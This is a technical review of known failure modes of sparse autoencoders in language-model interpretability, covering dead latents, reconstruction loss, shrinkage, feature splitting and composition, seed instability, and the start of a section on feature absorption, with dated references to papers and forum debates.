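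A low count of dead latents still doesn't guarantee that the revived ones are useful. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data and found that dead latents increased when very few latents could be active at once, despite the auxiliary loss. Many of them fired occasionally, but rarely enough to be counted as dead. The paper suggests that training had settled on poor solutions. These latents resemble the ultralow-density ones from 2023, but they appear in designs that no longer use an L1 penalty.

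### Latents that are dead before training starts

The auxiliary loss fails on some non-language models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with the same settings on many kinds of model. Almost no latents were dead in SAEs trained on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In the worst cases, the auxiliary loss could not bring the share below 75%. They could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

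They traced the difference to activations that are far from zero on average. Suppose one number in the activations is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A latent that starts with a weight of −0.01 on the large number gets −10 from it on every input, and the other numbers are too small to bring the total above zero, so the latent never fires. A latent that starts with a weight of +0.01 fires on every input. Most latents are therefore set to fire always or never before training begins.

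Simon and colleagues measure the problem with a ratio, γ, which divides the size of the average activation vector by the size of the typical variation around it. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of latents that ReLU keeps permanently off at the start is

Φ(−C/γ)

where C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. When γ is 1, the formula gives a share of one in 100,000. When γ is 8, roughly its value in a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, it gives about 30%. The share approaches 50% as γ grows, because about half of all random directions point away from the average. Competition for the top k places kills many more. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of initial death rates well, with rank correlations of 0.82 for deaths by ReLU and 0.89 for deaths in the top-k competition.

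Further training revives dead latents slowly, if at all. Latents that ReLU has shut off can recover only when the shared bias moves towards the average activation. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The auxiliary loss mainly stops other latents from dying during training, which explains why it helps at moderate values of γ and much less at high ones. It doesn't speed up the recovery of latents that are already dead.

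The remedy is to start training with the average activation already subtracted. In the ESM3 layer, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with the auxiliary loss, but almost none were dead with this change. The recovered latents were useful. An SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts with the change, while one with 8,192 latents captured only 73 without it. The dead latents in the larger SAE clearly did not mean that the model had no more features to find, contrary to the rule of thumb from 2022.

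In Evo1, a model of DNA, the remedy still left about 58% of latents dead after training, because nearly all the variation in the model's activations lay along 4 of 4,096 directions. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally prevented those deaths. Simon and colleagues concentrated on TopK SAEs and did not analyse latents that die during training because of an L1 penalty.

Bricken and colleagues had already used almost the same remedy in October 2023. They initialized the shared bias to the geometric median of the activations, a kind of average that is less sensitive to extreme values. The encoder that Templeton and colleagues described in 2024 has no shared bias. Simon and colleagues found that centring the activations made little difference in GPT-2 and Pythia, two language-model families with low values of γ, so the lack of a shared bias may not explain the dead latents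 in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

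## When was it shown that reconstructions make the model worse?

An SAE can have no dead latents and still lose information that the model needs. The two main SAE papers of 2023 both tested for this by splicing the SAE's reconstructions into the model, and in both the model predicted text less well. The fault had therefore been measured and made public by 4 October 2023. The size of the damage was harder to judge, because the usual score, loss recovered, makes it look small. OpenAI first expressed the damage as lost training compute in June 2024.

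### The first measurements

A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 25 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a language model with about 70 million parameters, with a reconstruction. The model's perplexity on the Pile, a large public collection of text, rose from 25 to 40. This is an increase in loss of about 0.47 nats, from ln 25 ≈ 3.22 to ln 40 ≈ 3.69. On a typical token, the probability the model gave to the right token fell by more than a third.

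They listed this among their limitations and concluded that their dictionaries failed to capture all the information in a layer. They hoped to try other designs, and to train SAEs to preserve the model's outputs rather than its activations. The figure comes from the revised paper, so it may be later than the first version, which is dated September 2023. It was public by February 2024, when Wright and Sharkey quoted it at the start of their post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*.

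The result from Bricken and colleagues has a firm date, 4 October 2023, but they reported it as a percentage. They compared three losses: the original model's, the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and the loss with the layer's activations deleted, meaning set to zero. The score is

loss recovered = (loss with activations deleted − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activations deleted − original loss)

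A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does no better than a row of zeros scores 0%. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, with 4,096 latents, scored 79%, meaning that using its reconstruction in place of the layer's output did 21% as much damage as deleting the layer would have. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, scored 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues asked readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further percent of the loss would take more latents to explain than the last. They also doubted that all their latents were interpretable, and uninterpretable latents still count towards the score. But they had shown that removing particular latents, such as the one for Arabic script, made the model worse at predicting the matching text, which they took as a sign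 that the 79% measured something real.

They also described a stricter test, which would replace each latent's value with one predicted from a written explanation of the latent. This would measure how much of the model people had understood, not just how much the SAE had copied. They estimated that the simplest version would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one 4,096-token passage and 100,000 latents.

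The two papers' results can't be compared directly because they come from different models and different kinds of layer, and because converting 0.47 nats into a percentage requires knowing the loss after deletion.

### How a high percentage can hide a large cost

An example from a later forum discussion shows how the score can mislead. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, deleting the activations raises it to 13, and splicing in a reconstruction raises it to 3. The loss recovered is (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91%. Yet the model's perplexity has risen from about 7 to about 20, which is much worse for a language model. The score is high because deleting the activations damages the model so badly that almost any replacement is good by comparison.

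The table shows how much this matters in practice, using losses that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published for layer 20 of Gemma-7B. The model's original loss is 2.54. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how much the loss would rise if an SAE recovered 90%.

| What is deleted | Loss after deletion | Rise in loss from deletion | Rise in loss at 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 19.59 | 17.05 | 1.70 |
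| Output of the MLP layer | 2.69 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Output of the attention layer | 2.57 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far, so deleting it ruins the model's predictions. A loss of 19.59 is a perplexity of more than 300 million. Guessing at random would do better, because its perplexity is only the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The MLP and attention layers each add only a little to the stream, and the model can mostly do without one of them. A score of 90% therefore means more than 100 times as much damage in the residual stream as in the MLP output. The damage also varies between layers of the residual stream. At 90%, the loss would rise by about 2.8 nats at layer 13 and about 1.0 at layer 27.

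Rajamanoharan and colleagues made two suggestions. The first was to replace the activations with their average instead of zeros when calculating the loss after deletion. An SAE with hardly any active latents outputs little more than a constant, and a constant near the average can give a much lower loss than zeros, so the usual formula gives such an SAE credit even though it explains nothing. The second suggestion was to report the rise in loss in nats, as they did in their next paper.

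They also pointed out that when SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model, all these scores rank them in the same order, because the original loss and the deletion loss are fixed. Loss recovered was therefore a reasonable way to show that a new design beat an old one, which is mostly what papers used it for, but a poor way to measure how much of a model an SAE had captured.

The critique has no single date. Bricken and colleagues had already said that a fraction of loss may mislead. The passage by Rajamanoharan and colleagues cites a paper from July 2024, so its current version is later than that, although their paper was already circulating by then. The argument had also come up in public early in 2024, over a widely used set of SAEs.

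### The argument over the GPT-2 dictionaries

When Joseph Bloom released his SAEs for GPT-2 small, he described their reconstruction scores as "pretty good". The original model's loss was about 3.3, and it stayed below 3.6 when any one of the reconstructions was spliced in. A commenter objected that 0.3 nats was a lot. On the Pile, it was roughly the difference between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, so splicing in an SAE might harm the model as much as making it nearly seven times smaller. Bloom had also measured only one SAE at a time. Tracing a computation through several layers would require splicing in several, and their errors might add up.

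Another researcher thought the objection was probably right but the comparison was inexact, because Bloom had measured loss on a different dataset and GPT-2 splits text into tokens differently from Pythia. There was also no smaller GPT-2 model to compare with. Bloom accepted the main point. He proposed changing the claim to say that the scores were good compared with his group's previous results, and said it bothered him that SAEs did not recover performance better.

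The discussion then turned to whether the loss mattered. One side held that an SAE needs a competitive loss only if the aim is to explain everything the model does. Someone who wants to explain a narrow task, or to monitor a model for lies, may not need one. The critic replied that good results on a narrow range of text are easy to get and prove little. In the extreme case of a single token in a single context, one direction reconstructs the activations perfectly without explaining how the model behaves elsewhere. If a network relies on general algorithms, an SAE that has found the parts of those algorithms should work on all kinds of text.

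Defenders answered that explanations of narrow tasks had carried over to new examples, including ones designed to break them. They also doubted that large models rely on a small number of general algorithms, since a model's abilities might come from a huge number of crude rules of thumb. The participants agreed that this question was hard to settle. The answer affects how serious the fault is, because a rise in loss is much more worrying if the reconstruction leaves out something the model uses everywhere.

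Anders and Bloom followed up in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by testing what the spliced model could no longer do. They noted that good SAEs typically recover 80–99% of the loss relative to a baseline they called generous, and that a model at 80% performs like a much smaller one.

Anders and Bloom's first test used 100,000 tokens of web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. Bloom had trained the SAEs on passages of only 128 tokens. The SAEs worked reasonably well up to that length, but further into a passage the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and the model's loss all rose sharply, especially in the early layers. An average loss measured on short passages would not have shown this. Training on longer passages might fix the problem, although Anders and Bloom could not rule out that long passages are just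 harder to reconstruct.

The second test used 1,000 questions from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model must supply the missing last word of a passage. GPT-2 small got 26.6% right on its own. Splicing in reconstructions from early layers did little harm to this score, while reconstructions from late layers lowered it noticeably. All the dictionaries were the same size, so the late ones may have had too few latents for the features at those layers. Layers 10 and 11 gave about the same loss, but accuracy was worse with layer 11.

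They also ran two SAEs in sequence, replacing the activations at an early layer with the first SAE's reconstruction and then using the second to reconstruct the resulting activations at a later layer. The second SAE usually did worse than on the original activations, and the one at layer 9 did worse whichever earlier layer they had replaced. This supports the commenter's worry that errors add up.

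*Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* did not establish why reconstructions made the model worse, but it suggested several possible reasons. Researchers might be training SAEs badly or allowing too few latents to be active. Some of the information in the activations might not be sparse, in which case SAEs would systematically miss it. The basic assumptions behind SAEs could also be wrong. The errors looked close to random on individual Lambada questions, raising the probability of the right answer at some layers and lowering it at others. However, Wes Gurnee found in the same year that SAE errors do more harm than random errors of the same size.

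### Shrinkage

By then researchers had identified one cause, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make latents too small. Take a latent that has its direction to itself and should have the value a. If it takes the value g instead, its contribution to the training loss is

(a − g)² + λg

The slope of this expression is zero when g = a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 1, the best value is 1.5, as in the earlier example. The latent loses the same amount, λ/2, whatever its proper strength, so weak features lose the largest share. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 comes out at 9.5, one of strength 1 comes out at 0.5, and one of strength 0.5 disappears. The later layers of the model then receive weaker signals than those they were trained on.

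Lee Sharkey's comment about undershooting latents, quoted earlier, appears to be the first public mention of the effect in SAEs. In February 2024 Wright and Sharkey named it feature suppression and offered it as a reason why reconstructions such as the one in Pythia-70M fell short. To correct it, they trained the SAE as usual and then retrained some of its parameters without the sparsity penalty. The penalty is no longer needed at that stage because the SAE has already learned which latents should fire, and the retraining only has to correct how strongly they do.

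Anthropic's interpretability team took up the problem in its update of the same month, under the name shrinkage. The team had come to believe that shrinkage was at least partly to blame for SAEs recovering less of the loss than it had hoped. It had tried replacing the L1 penalty on a latent's value f with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

For small activations, this penalty has the same slope as an L1 penalty of weight A, so it still discourages a latent from firing unnecessarily. For large activations, it levels off. If A and B are both 1, the slope is 1 at f = 0, about 0.42 at f = 1 and about 0.01 at f = 3, so the penalty barely shrinks a strongly active latent.

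The new SAEs did better on the usual scores, often by a wide margin, recovering more of the loss with the same number of active latents. But their latents were much harder to interpret, and more of them fired very often, some on over 10% of inputs. The team tried many settings, but none fixed either problem, and it put the idea aside. It was enthusiastic about Wright and Sharkey's approach, which keeps the L1 penalty while the latents are forming. The results also show that loss recovered can improve greatly while the dictionary becomes less useful to people.

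Rajamanoharan and colleagues built the repair into the SAE itself. In an ordinary SAE, one number determines both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Their Gated SAE calculates two numbers. The latent fires if the first number, the gate, is above zero, and the second number sets its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. In the example above, the penalty might lower the gate from 2 to 1.5, but the latent would still fire, and the second number can be the correct 2.

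An on-off switch has no slope to train on, so the penalty acts on the gate's value before the switch. An extra term in the training loss keeps the penalty from closing every gate by requiring the gate values to give a reasonable reconstruction on their own. The two numbers share encoder directions, so the design adds only two parameters per latent.

To measure shrinkage, the team calculated by what factor the reconstructions were too small. In symbols, the factor is

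average of ‖x̂‖² / average of x̂ · x

If x is always 2 and x̂ is always 1.5, the formula gives 2.25 / 3 = 0.75, which is correct because the reconstruction is three quarters of its proper size. Comparing only the lengths of x and x̂ would not work. If x is (2, 1) and the SAE has a latent only for the first direction, the best it can return is (2, 0). This is shorter than x even though the latent has exactly the right value, and the formula correctly gives 4 / 4 = 1.

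The Gated SAEs scored about 1. The ordinary SAEs scored lower, and their scores fell as the penalty increased. Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction, and they did not have the drawback of the tanh penalty. In a blind comparison, raters judged 342 latents from both designs on two models and found them about equally interpretable. The small difference in favour of the Gated SAEs was not statistically significant.

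Shrinkage was a smaller part of the problem than the early discussion suggested. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took an ordinary SAE trained on a one-layer model, froze its directions, and let it relearn only how strongly each latent fired, much as Wright and Sharkey had done. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE. The rest of the gap came from the Gated SAE's better encoder and decoder directions. The L1 penalty had apparently affected the directions the SAE learned as well as the size of its latents, and rescaling the latents could not correct the directions.

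### The cost in training compute

OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 is a good test of how much damage remains without shrinkage, because its TopK design has no L1 penalty. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual formula, a figure Gao and colleagues reported in a footnote "for completeness". They argued that deleting the residual stream, the formula's baseline, raises the loss so much that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score highly.

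In the main text they used a different measure. Training a language model with more compute lowers its loss along a fairly predictable curve, so they worked out how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the model with the SAE spliced in. The tenth of GPT-4's compute mentioned earlier comes from this method, and it describes the same SAE as the 98.2%.

The two figures are compatible because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. If deletion raised GPT-4's loss by 11 nats, as in the invented example above, recovering 98.2% of that would still leave the loss about 0.2 nats higher. A developer may need several times the training compute to lower a strong model's loss by 0.2 nats.

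Gao and colleagues also found that reconstruction error alone does not fully predict how much the reconstructions harm the model. On GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs raised the model's loss less than other designs with the same number of active latents and the same reconstruction error. Among SAEs of one design that differed only in size, however, a smaller error reliably came with a smaller rise in loss, so their larger dictionaries did reduce the harm.

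Critics of SAEs took up the compute measure. In a later forum discussion, one of them argued that many people outside interpretability did not realise how much SAEs reduced a model's performance, partly because almost all papers reported scores on a linear scale. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are half a nat. He guessed that most SAEs would leave a model performing as if it had between 1% and 10% of its training compute, or less. He admitted that he had found most papers' scores hard to convert, so his figure was an estimate, not the result of a survey.

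Researchers who worked on SAEs largely agreed with him about the scores. Some preferred to use the rise in loss itself, because converting it to compute requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, but outside groups often have nothing comparable for the models they study. One researcher guessed that SAEs could be useful even if the rise in loss was equivalent to a large cut in training compute, and wanted to judge them by how well they worked for particular tasks. The critic warned that good reconstruction would not be enough either, since the model's own neurons reconstruct its activations perfectly but explain very little.

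## When was feature splitting reported, and when did it become a warning?

A larger dictionary can score better than a smaller one just by dividing up what the smaller one had already found. Bricken and colleagues called this "feature splitting" on 4 October 2023 and thought it mostly harmless. It became a warning on 22 February 2024, when a forum post argued that the sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for learning combinations of features instead of the features themselves. The first sign that dictionary size mattered came earlier, in December 2022.

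### Dictionaries that disagreed

Two dictionaries are awkward to compare because their latents come in no particular order. *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* used a measure called mean max cosine similarity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each direction aᵢ in the smaller dictionary, the measure finds the most similar direction bⱼ in the larger one, and then averages the results over all n directions:

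MMCS = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Suppose the smaller dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the larger contains (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The best matches have similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the MMCS is 0.9.

The Conjecture researchers reasoned that correct dictionaries should agree with each other, while wrong ones can differ in many ways. Two dictionaries that are both large enough should both contain the true features, and the measure ignores any extra latents in the larger one. A dictionary that is too small has to learn mixtures of features, which will match the larger dictionary poorly. Similarity should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size, and it did in their artificial data.

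On the language model, the similarities were much lower, and the directions in dictionaries of different sizes were "often quite different". The researchers considered noise and unfinished training as explanations, but also the possibility that a real feature has no single consistent direction, which would be a much deeper problem for the method. Sharkey later suspected that these SAEs were undertrained, which makes the result hard to interpret. It was an early observation that the directions an SAE finds depend on dictionary size, but nobody had yet seen one latent split into several.

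### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 encodes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent that seemed to fire on all base64 text in a dictionary of 512 latents. They found three base64 latents in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384.

Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart, since one preferred letters and the other digits. They predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits, probably because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another. The third latent made no obvious sense until the group noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. It fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. No one had gone looking for that distinction, so it is good evidence that some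 splits reflect something in the model.

The group conjectured that an SAE with unlimited latents would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A smaller dictionary represents the same features with broader latents. On this view, the number of latents sets the level of detail, so choosing the wrong number does little harm, and a small dictionary is a useful summary of a large model.

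The view also explained why small dictionaries contained latents that fired on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These latents had seemed pointless, because the model could have learned what usually follows a token without using this layer. In larger dictionaries, the "P" latent was replaced by many latents for "P" in different contexts, and these did have a purpose.

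The same paper contains reasons for doubt. Latents from one dictionary could merge as well as divide in the next, so the splits did not form a tidy tree. Features might also form continuous families instead of separate directions, and the group wrote that in some such theories finding the "correct number of features" may not be well-posed. The group also found hundreds of latents for the word "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. The model might store each pairing as a unit, or it might store "the" and "physics" separately, with the L1 penalty pushing the SAE to join them.

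Bricken and colleagues thought at least part of the splitting came from the model itself. A model that stores "the" and physics separately can only add their effects, raising the probability of words that follow "the" and of words common in physics. With a dedicated feature for "the" in physics text, it can predict the noun phrases that follow more sharply. Still, the discussion section raised the suspicion about the penalty as a possibility in October 2023.

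### The case that sparsity creates combinations

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, built an argument on that possibility. For example, if two features, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), are both present with strength 1, the input is x = (1, 1). An SAE with a latent for each feature reconstructs x exactly, with latents of 1 and 1 and an L1 penalty of 2. An SAE with one latent for the combination gives it the direction (0.71, 0.71), since dictionary directions have length 1. That latent also reconstructs x exactly, with a value of √2 ≈ 1.41, so the L1 penalty is 29% lower.

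The reduction in the L1 penalty grows with the number of features combined. Four features at right angles add 4 to the penalty as separate latents but only 2 as one combined latent. Training therefore favors increasingly specific combinations when an SAE has latents to spare. This remains true when TopK replaces the L1 penalty, because a latent that combines two features takes up one of the k places instead of two.

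The saving disappears if the latents for A and B also fire on the combination, so the encoder has to keep them silent. A commenter showed that it can. In a version with unit-length dictionary directions, the three latents are

- A alone: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- B alone: ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- both: ReLU(1.41(x₁ + x₂) − 1.41)

The input (1, 0) gives activations of 1, 0 and 0, and (1, 1) gives 0, 0 and 1.41, so exactly one latent fires each time. But if A and B are both present at strength 0.5, none of the three fires. Till expected an SAE to handle varying proportions by learning several combined latents for the same pair, which would use up even more of the dictionary.

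A combined latent may also displace a rare feature. Suppose the SAE has only three latents, and a third feature, C, is at right angles to A and B. Let λ be 0.1 and ignore shrinkage. Each time A and B occur together, the combined latent lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.59, or about 0.06. Each time C occurs without its own latent, the squared error rises by 1 and the penalty falls by 0.1, so the loss rises by 0.9. The total loss is therefore lower with the combined latent if A and B occur together more than about 15 times as often as C. A wider dictionary has room for C, but also for more combinations.

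Till used this to reinterpret the October 2023 results. If the model stores "the", "mathematics" and "topology" separately, a small SAE would first learn the common pairing of "the" with mathematics. A larger one could also learn the rarer combination of "the", mathematics and topology. The latents would grow more specific as the dictionary grew, as Bricken and colleagues had seen, but they would be moving away from the model's own features. They would also point in similar directions, because they share the "the" component. On this view, narrower meanings and similar directions are not evidence that the latents are converging on the model's own features.

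Till proposed adding a penalty for dictionary directions that are not at right angles to each other, and predicted that it would make reconstruction much worse if the model's features were really clustered. A commenter tried it on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 18 active latents instead of 17. This mildly supports the combination view, but the test was one quick run, and nobody checked whether the new latents were simpler. Another commenter found that the latents of an existing GPT-2 SAE were much less orthogonal than random directions, which both views predict.

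A commenter in the discussion also pointed out that, with unlimited latents and data, an SAE could in principle give every possible input its own latent. Reconstruction and sparsity would both be perfect, but the dictionary would capture none of the structure in the data. Till doubted that a one-layer encoder could stop neighbouring latents from activating, so this extreme case may be impossible in practice. The commenter still preferred too much splitting to too little, because researchers can trace a computation through features that are split too finely.

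### What the toy models showed

A toy model can test the argument because its builder knows the true features. One commenter on Till's post had already built toy models and reported an SAE that "has not learned a single atomic feature"; its latents were all composites. The commenter called this a minimal proof of concept that could not show the same would happen in a larger model.

Three weeks later, on 14 March, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) reported a fuller test in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They adapted one of Anthropic's toy models so that each data point was made of a set of features, and used only two hidden dimensions so that they could plot the results. The title gives their conclusion, which a reader challenged in the comments under the post. The reader worked through the mathematics and argued that the true features of the first dataset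 were not the ones the team had intended. One of the team agreed that the SAE wasn't really learning composed features there. The reader made a similar objection to the second dataset, whose points were spread evenly over a square, because the main directions of a square are its diagonals, not its sides.

The reader also pointed out that people expect an L1 penalty to find true features because it favors sparser descriptions. If two features nearly always occur together, the pair is not obviously the wrong unit. The toy models show that an SAE can learn composites, but not how often this happens in a language model.

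### Stitching dictionaries together

By mid-2024 researchers had a way to measure how much of what a larger SAE learned was new. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, took two SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 and 1,536 latents. They added each latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one, one at a time, and checked whether the reconstruction error fell. The error should fall if the latent carries new information, and rise if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice.

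| Similarity to the closest latent in the smaller SAE | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 dissimilar latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the smaller SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, fired on words such as "suggest" and "note". The simple form of the resolution view does not easily explain this, because the smaller SAE missed "make sure" rather than including it in a broader feature. The authors admitted that the 0.7 threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

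Other results fitted the resolution view well. In reply to a question, the authors reported that a single weekday latent in the smallest SAE became separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in an SAE with 49,152 latents. It is hard to see Monday as a needless combination, and the weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the directions for the days.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, extended the work to eight GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents and two SAEs from Gemma Scope. They asked whether any dictionary size gives "canonical" units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. The larger dictionaries contained novel latents, so the smaller ones were incomplete. Some latents in the larger dictionaries also resembled several latents in a smaller one, as would happen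 if the larger SAE combined latents rather than only splitting them. In their example, a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, such as "blue square", so that only one has to fire for each object.

To test whether latents could be broken down, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split the direction for "Einstein" into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. For 1,000 latents, a language model was given descriptions of the pieces and asked to pick the original latent from five candidates. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the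 same size as the meta-SAE.

This is the best evidence for combination in a real language model, but it does not prove it. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the pieces it found leave out nearly half of what distinguishes the latents. Bricken and colleagues had also argued that features with similar effects should have similar directions. Even if the model has its own feature for Einstein, that feature may well lie near those for other scientists and other Germans, and a meta-SAE would still find the common parts. Leask and colleagues concluded that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and choose one to suit the task. They studied only two language models, and no dictionary as large as Anthropic's.

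### The same data with a different seed

If an SAE finds a model's real features, retraining it from a different random starting point should give the same features. The early evidence was reassuring. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer language models with different seeds and an SAE on each. The typical latent had an activation correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other SAE, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They suggested that some poor matches came from features that had split differently. Braun, Taylor and colleagues reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (May 2024) that their training runs were robust to two seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the data.

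The first strong evidence against this came in January 2025. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the random starting weights differed. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the dictionary directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

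Two SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents. When seven more seeds were added, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared 30%. The latents without a counterpart were often interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match fired on fragments of words. Anyone who trained only one SAE could have missed the country-name latent.

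The type of SAE also mattered. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, which may be why earlier studies had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries. In the version of the paper published in 2026, Paulo and Belrose add that TopK's abrupt cut-off may make training more likely to settle on different solutions. They also learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so comparisons within that collection may make SAEs look more consistent than they are.

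Paulo and Belrose found that two large dictionaries agreed less than two small ones. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the resolution view, because larger dictionaries should agree more if they are converging on one idealised set of features. However, agreement also rose with longer training, and larger dictionaries generally need more training.

### Too little training, or no unique answer?

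Two papers at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML suggest that training length explains much of the disagreement. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* used the similarity measure from 2022 but compared the scores with chance. The chance level is well above zero, because among thousands of random directions one will usually lie fairly close to any given direction. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the SAE's reconstruction stopped improving within 20 passes through the data (epochs), but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level.

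On Pythia-410M, Liu found that dictionaries of very different sizes all reached agreement of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance when trained for long enough. This weakens the argument that agreement falls with dictionary size, although a multiple of chance can't be converted into a percentage of shared latents. Liu also found that resampling dead latents raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below that of an SAE without resampling.

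The other paper, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that with limited computing, dictionary directions from different seeds could agree no more than 1.5% better than chance even when reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training made the directions agree more, but agreement on when latents fire and what they do lagged behind. Stopping training when the error stops falling, a natural choice, may therefore produce a dictionary that depends largely on its seed. This could also explain the mismatched dictionaries of 2022.

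The encoder may be another cause, in which case some of the variation comes from the SAE rather than the model under study. A commenter on the stitching post had argued that a single-layer encoder is too weak to find the best sparse description of an input. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best latents on each input, and reports better agreement between seeds on several vision and language models.

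In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders across many seeds, models and dictionary sizes. They found that the latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable latents each made little difference and mostly fired on rare surface details of the text. But different seeds often found the same small subspace and divided it differently, so the unstable latents were not just noise.

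For example, one SAE might cover a flat plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another might cover it with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest match between the two sets has a similarity of cos 60° = 0.5, which would fail the 0.7 test even though both describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data, where SAEs recovered the right subspace without agreeing on the latents inside it. Features like these have no true list for a larger dictionary to converge on, a possibility Bricken and colleagues had allowed in 2023 when they wrote about continuous families of features. The splits may still follow something real in the model, but the number of pieces and where they divide depend on the SAE.

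## When was feature absorption first seen, and when was it named?

*A is for Absorption* measured and named feature absorption on 22 September 2024, but Bricken and colleagues had probably seen an instance a year earlier in their Arabic-script latent. Cunningham and colleagues described a similar gap in an apostrophe latent, but that was more likely ordinary splitting. When a latent splits, its pieces are usually easy to find, and together they still cover the general concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still looks right after it has stopped firing on some of its cases.

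### A task with known answers

To show that a latent misses cases, researchers need a full list of the cases it should catch, and few concepts have one. *A is for Absorption* therefore uses spelling. Every token made of English letters has a known first letter, so researchers could count a latent's hits and misses without judging what a passage was about.

They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few solved examples, such as "tartan" beginning with T, followed by a new word, such as "dog". They took the residual-stream activations at the new word. The model named first letters well, even for long tokens.

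The team tested whether the model represents the letter at that point in its computation, because a known spelling does not prove that it does. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that each rely on a single direction in the activations. They trained one probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. If the S probe detects the letter in a word but the S latent does not activate, the latent has missed information that was present in the activations.

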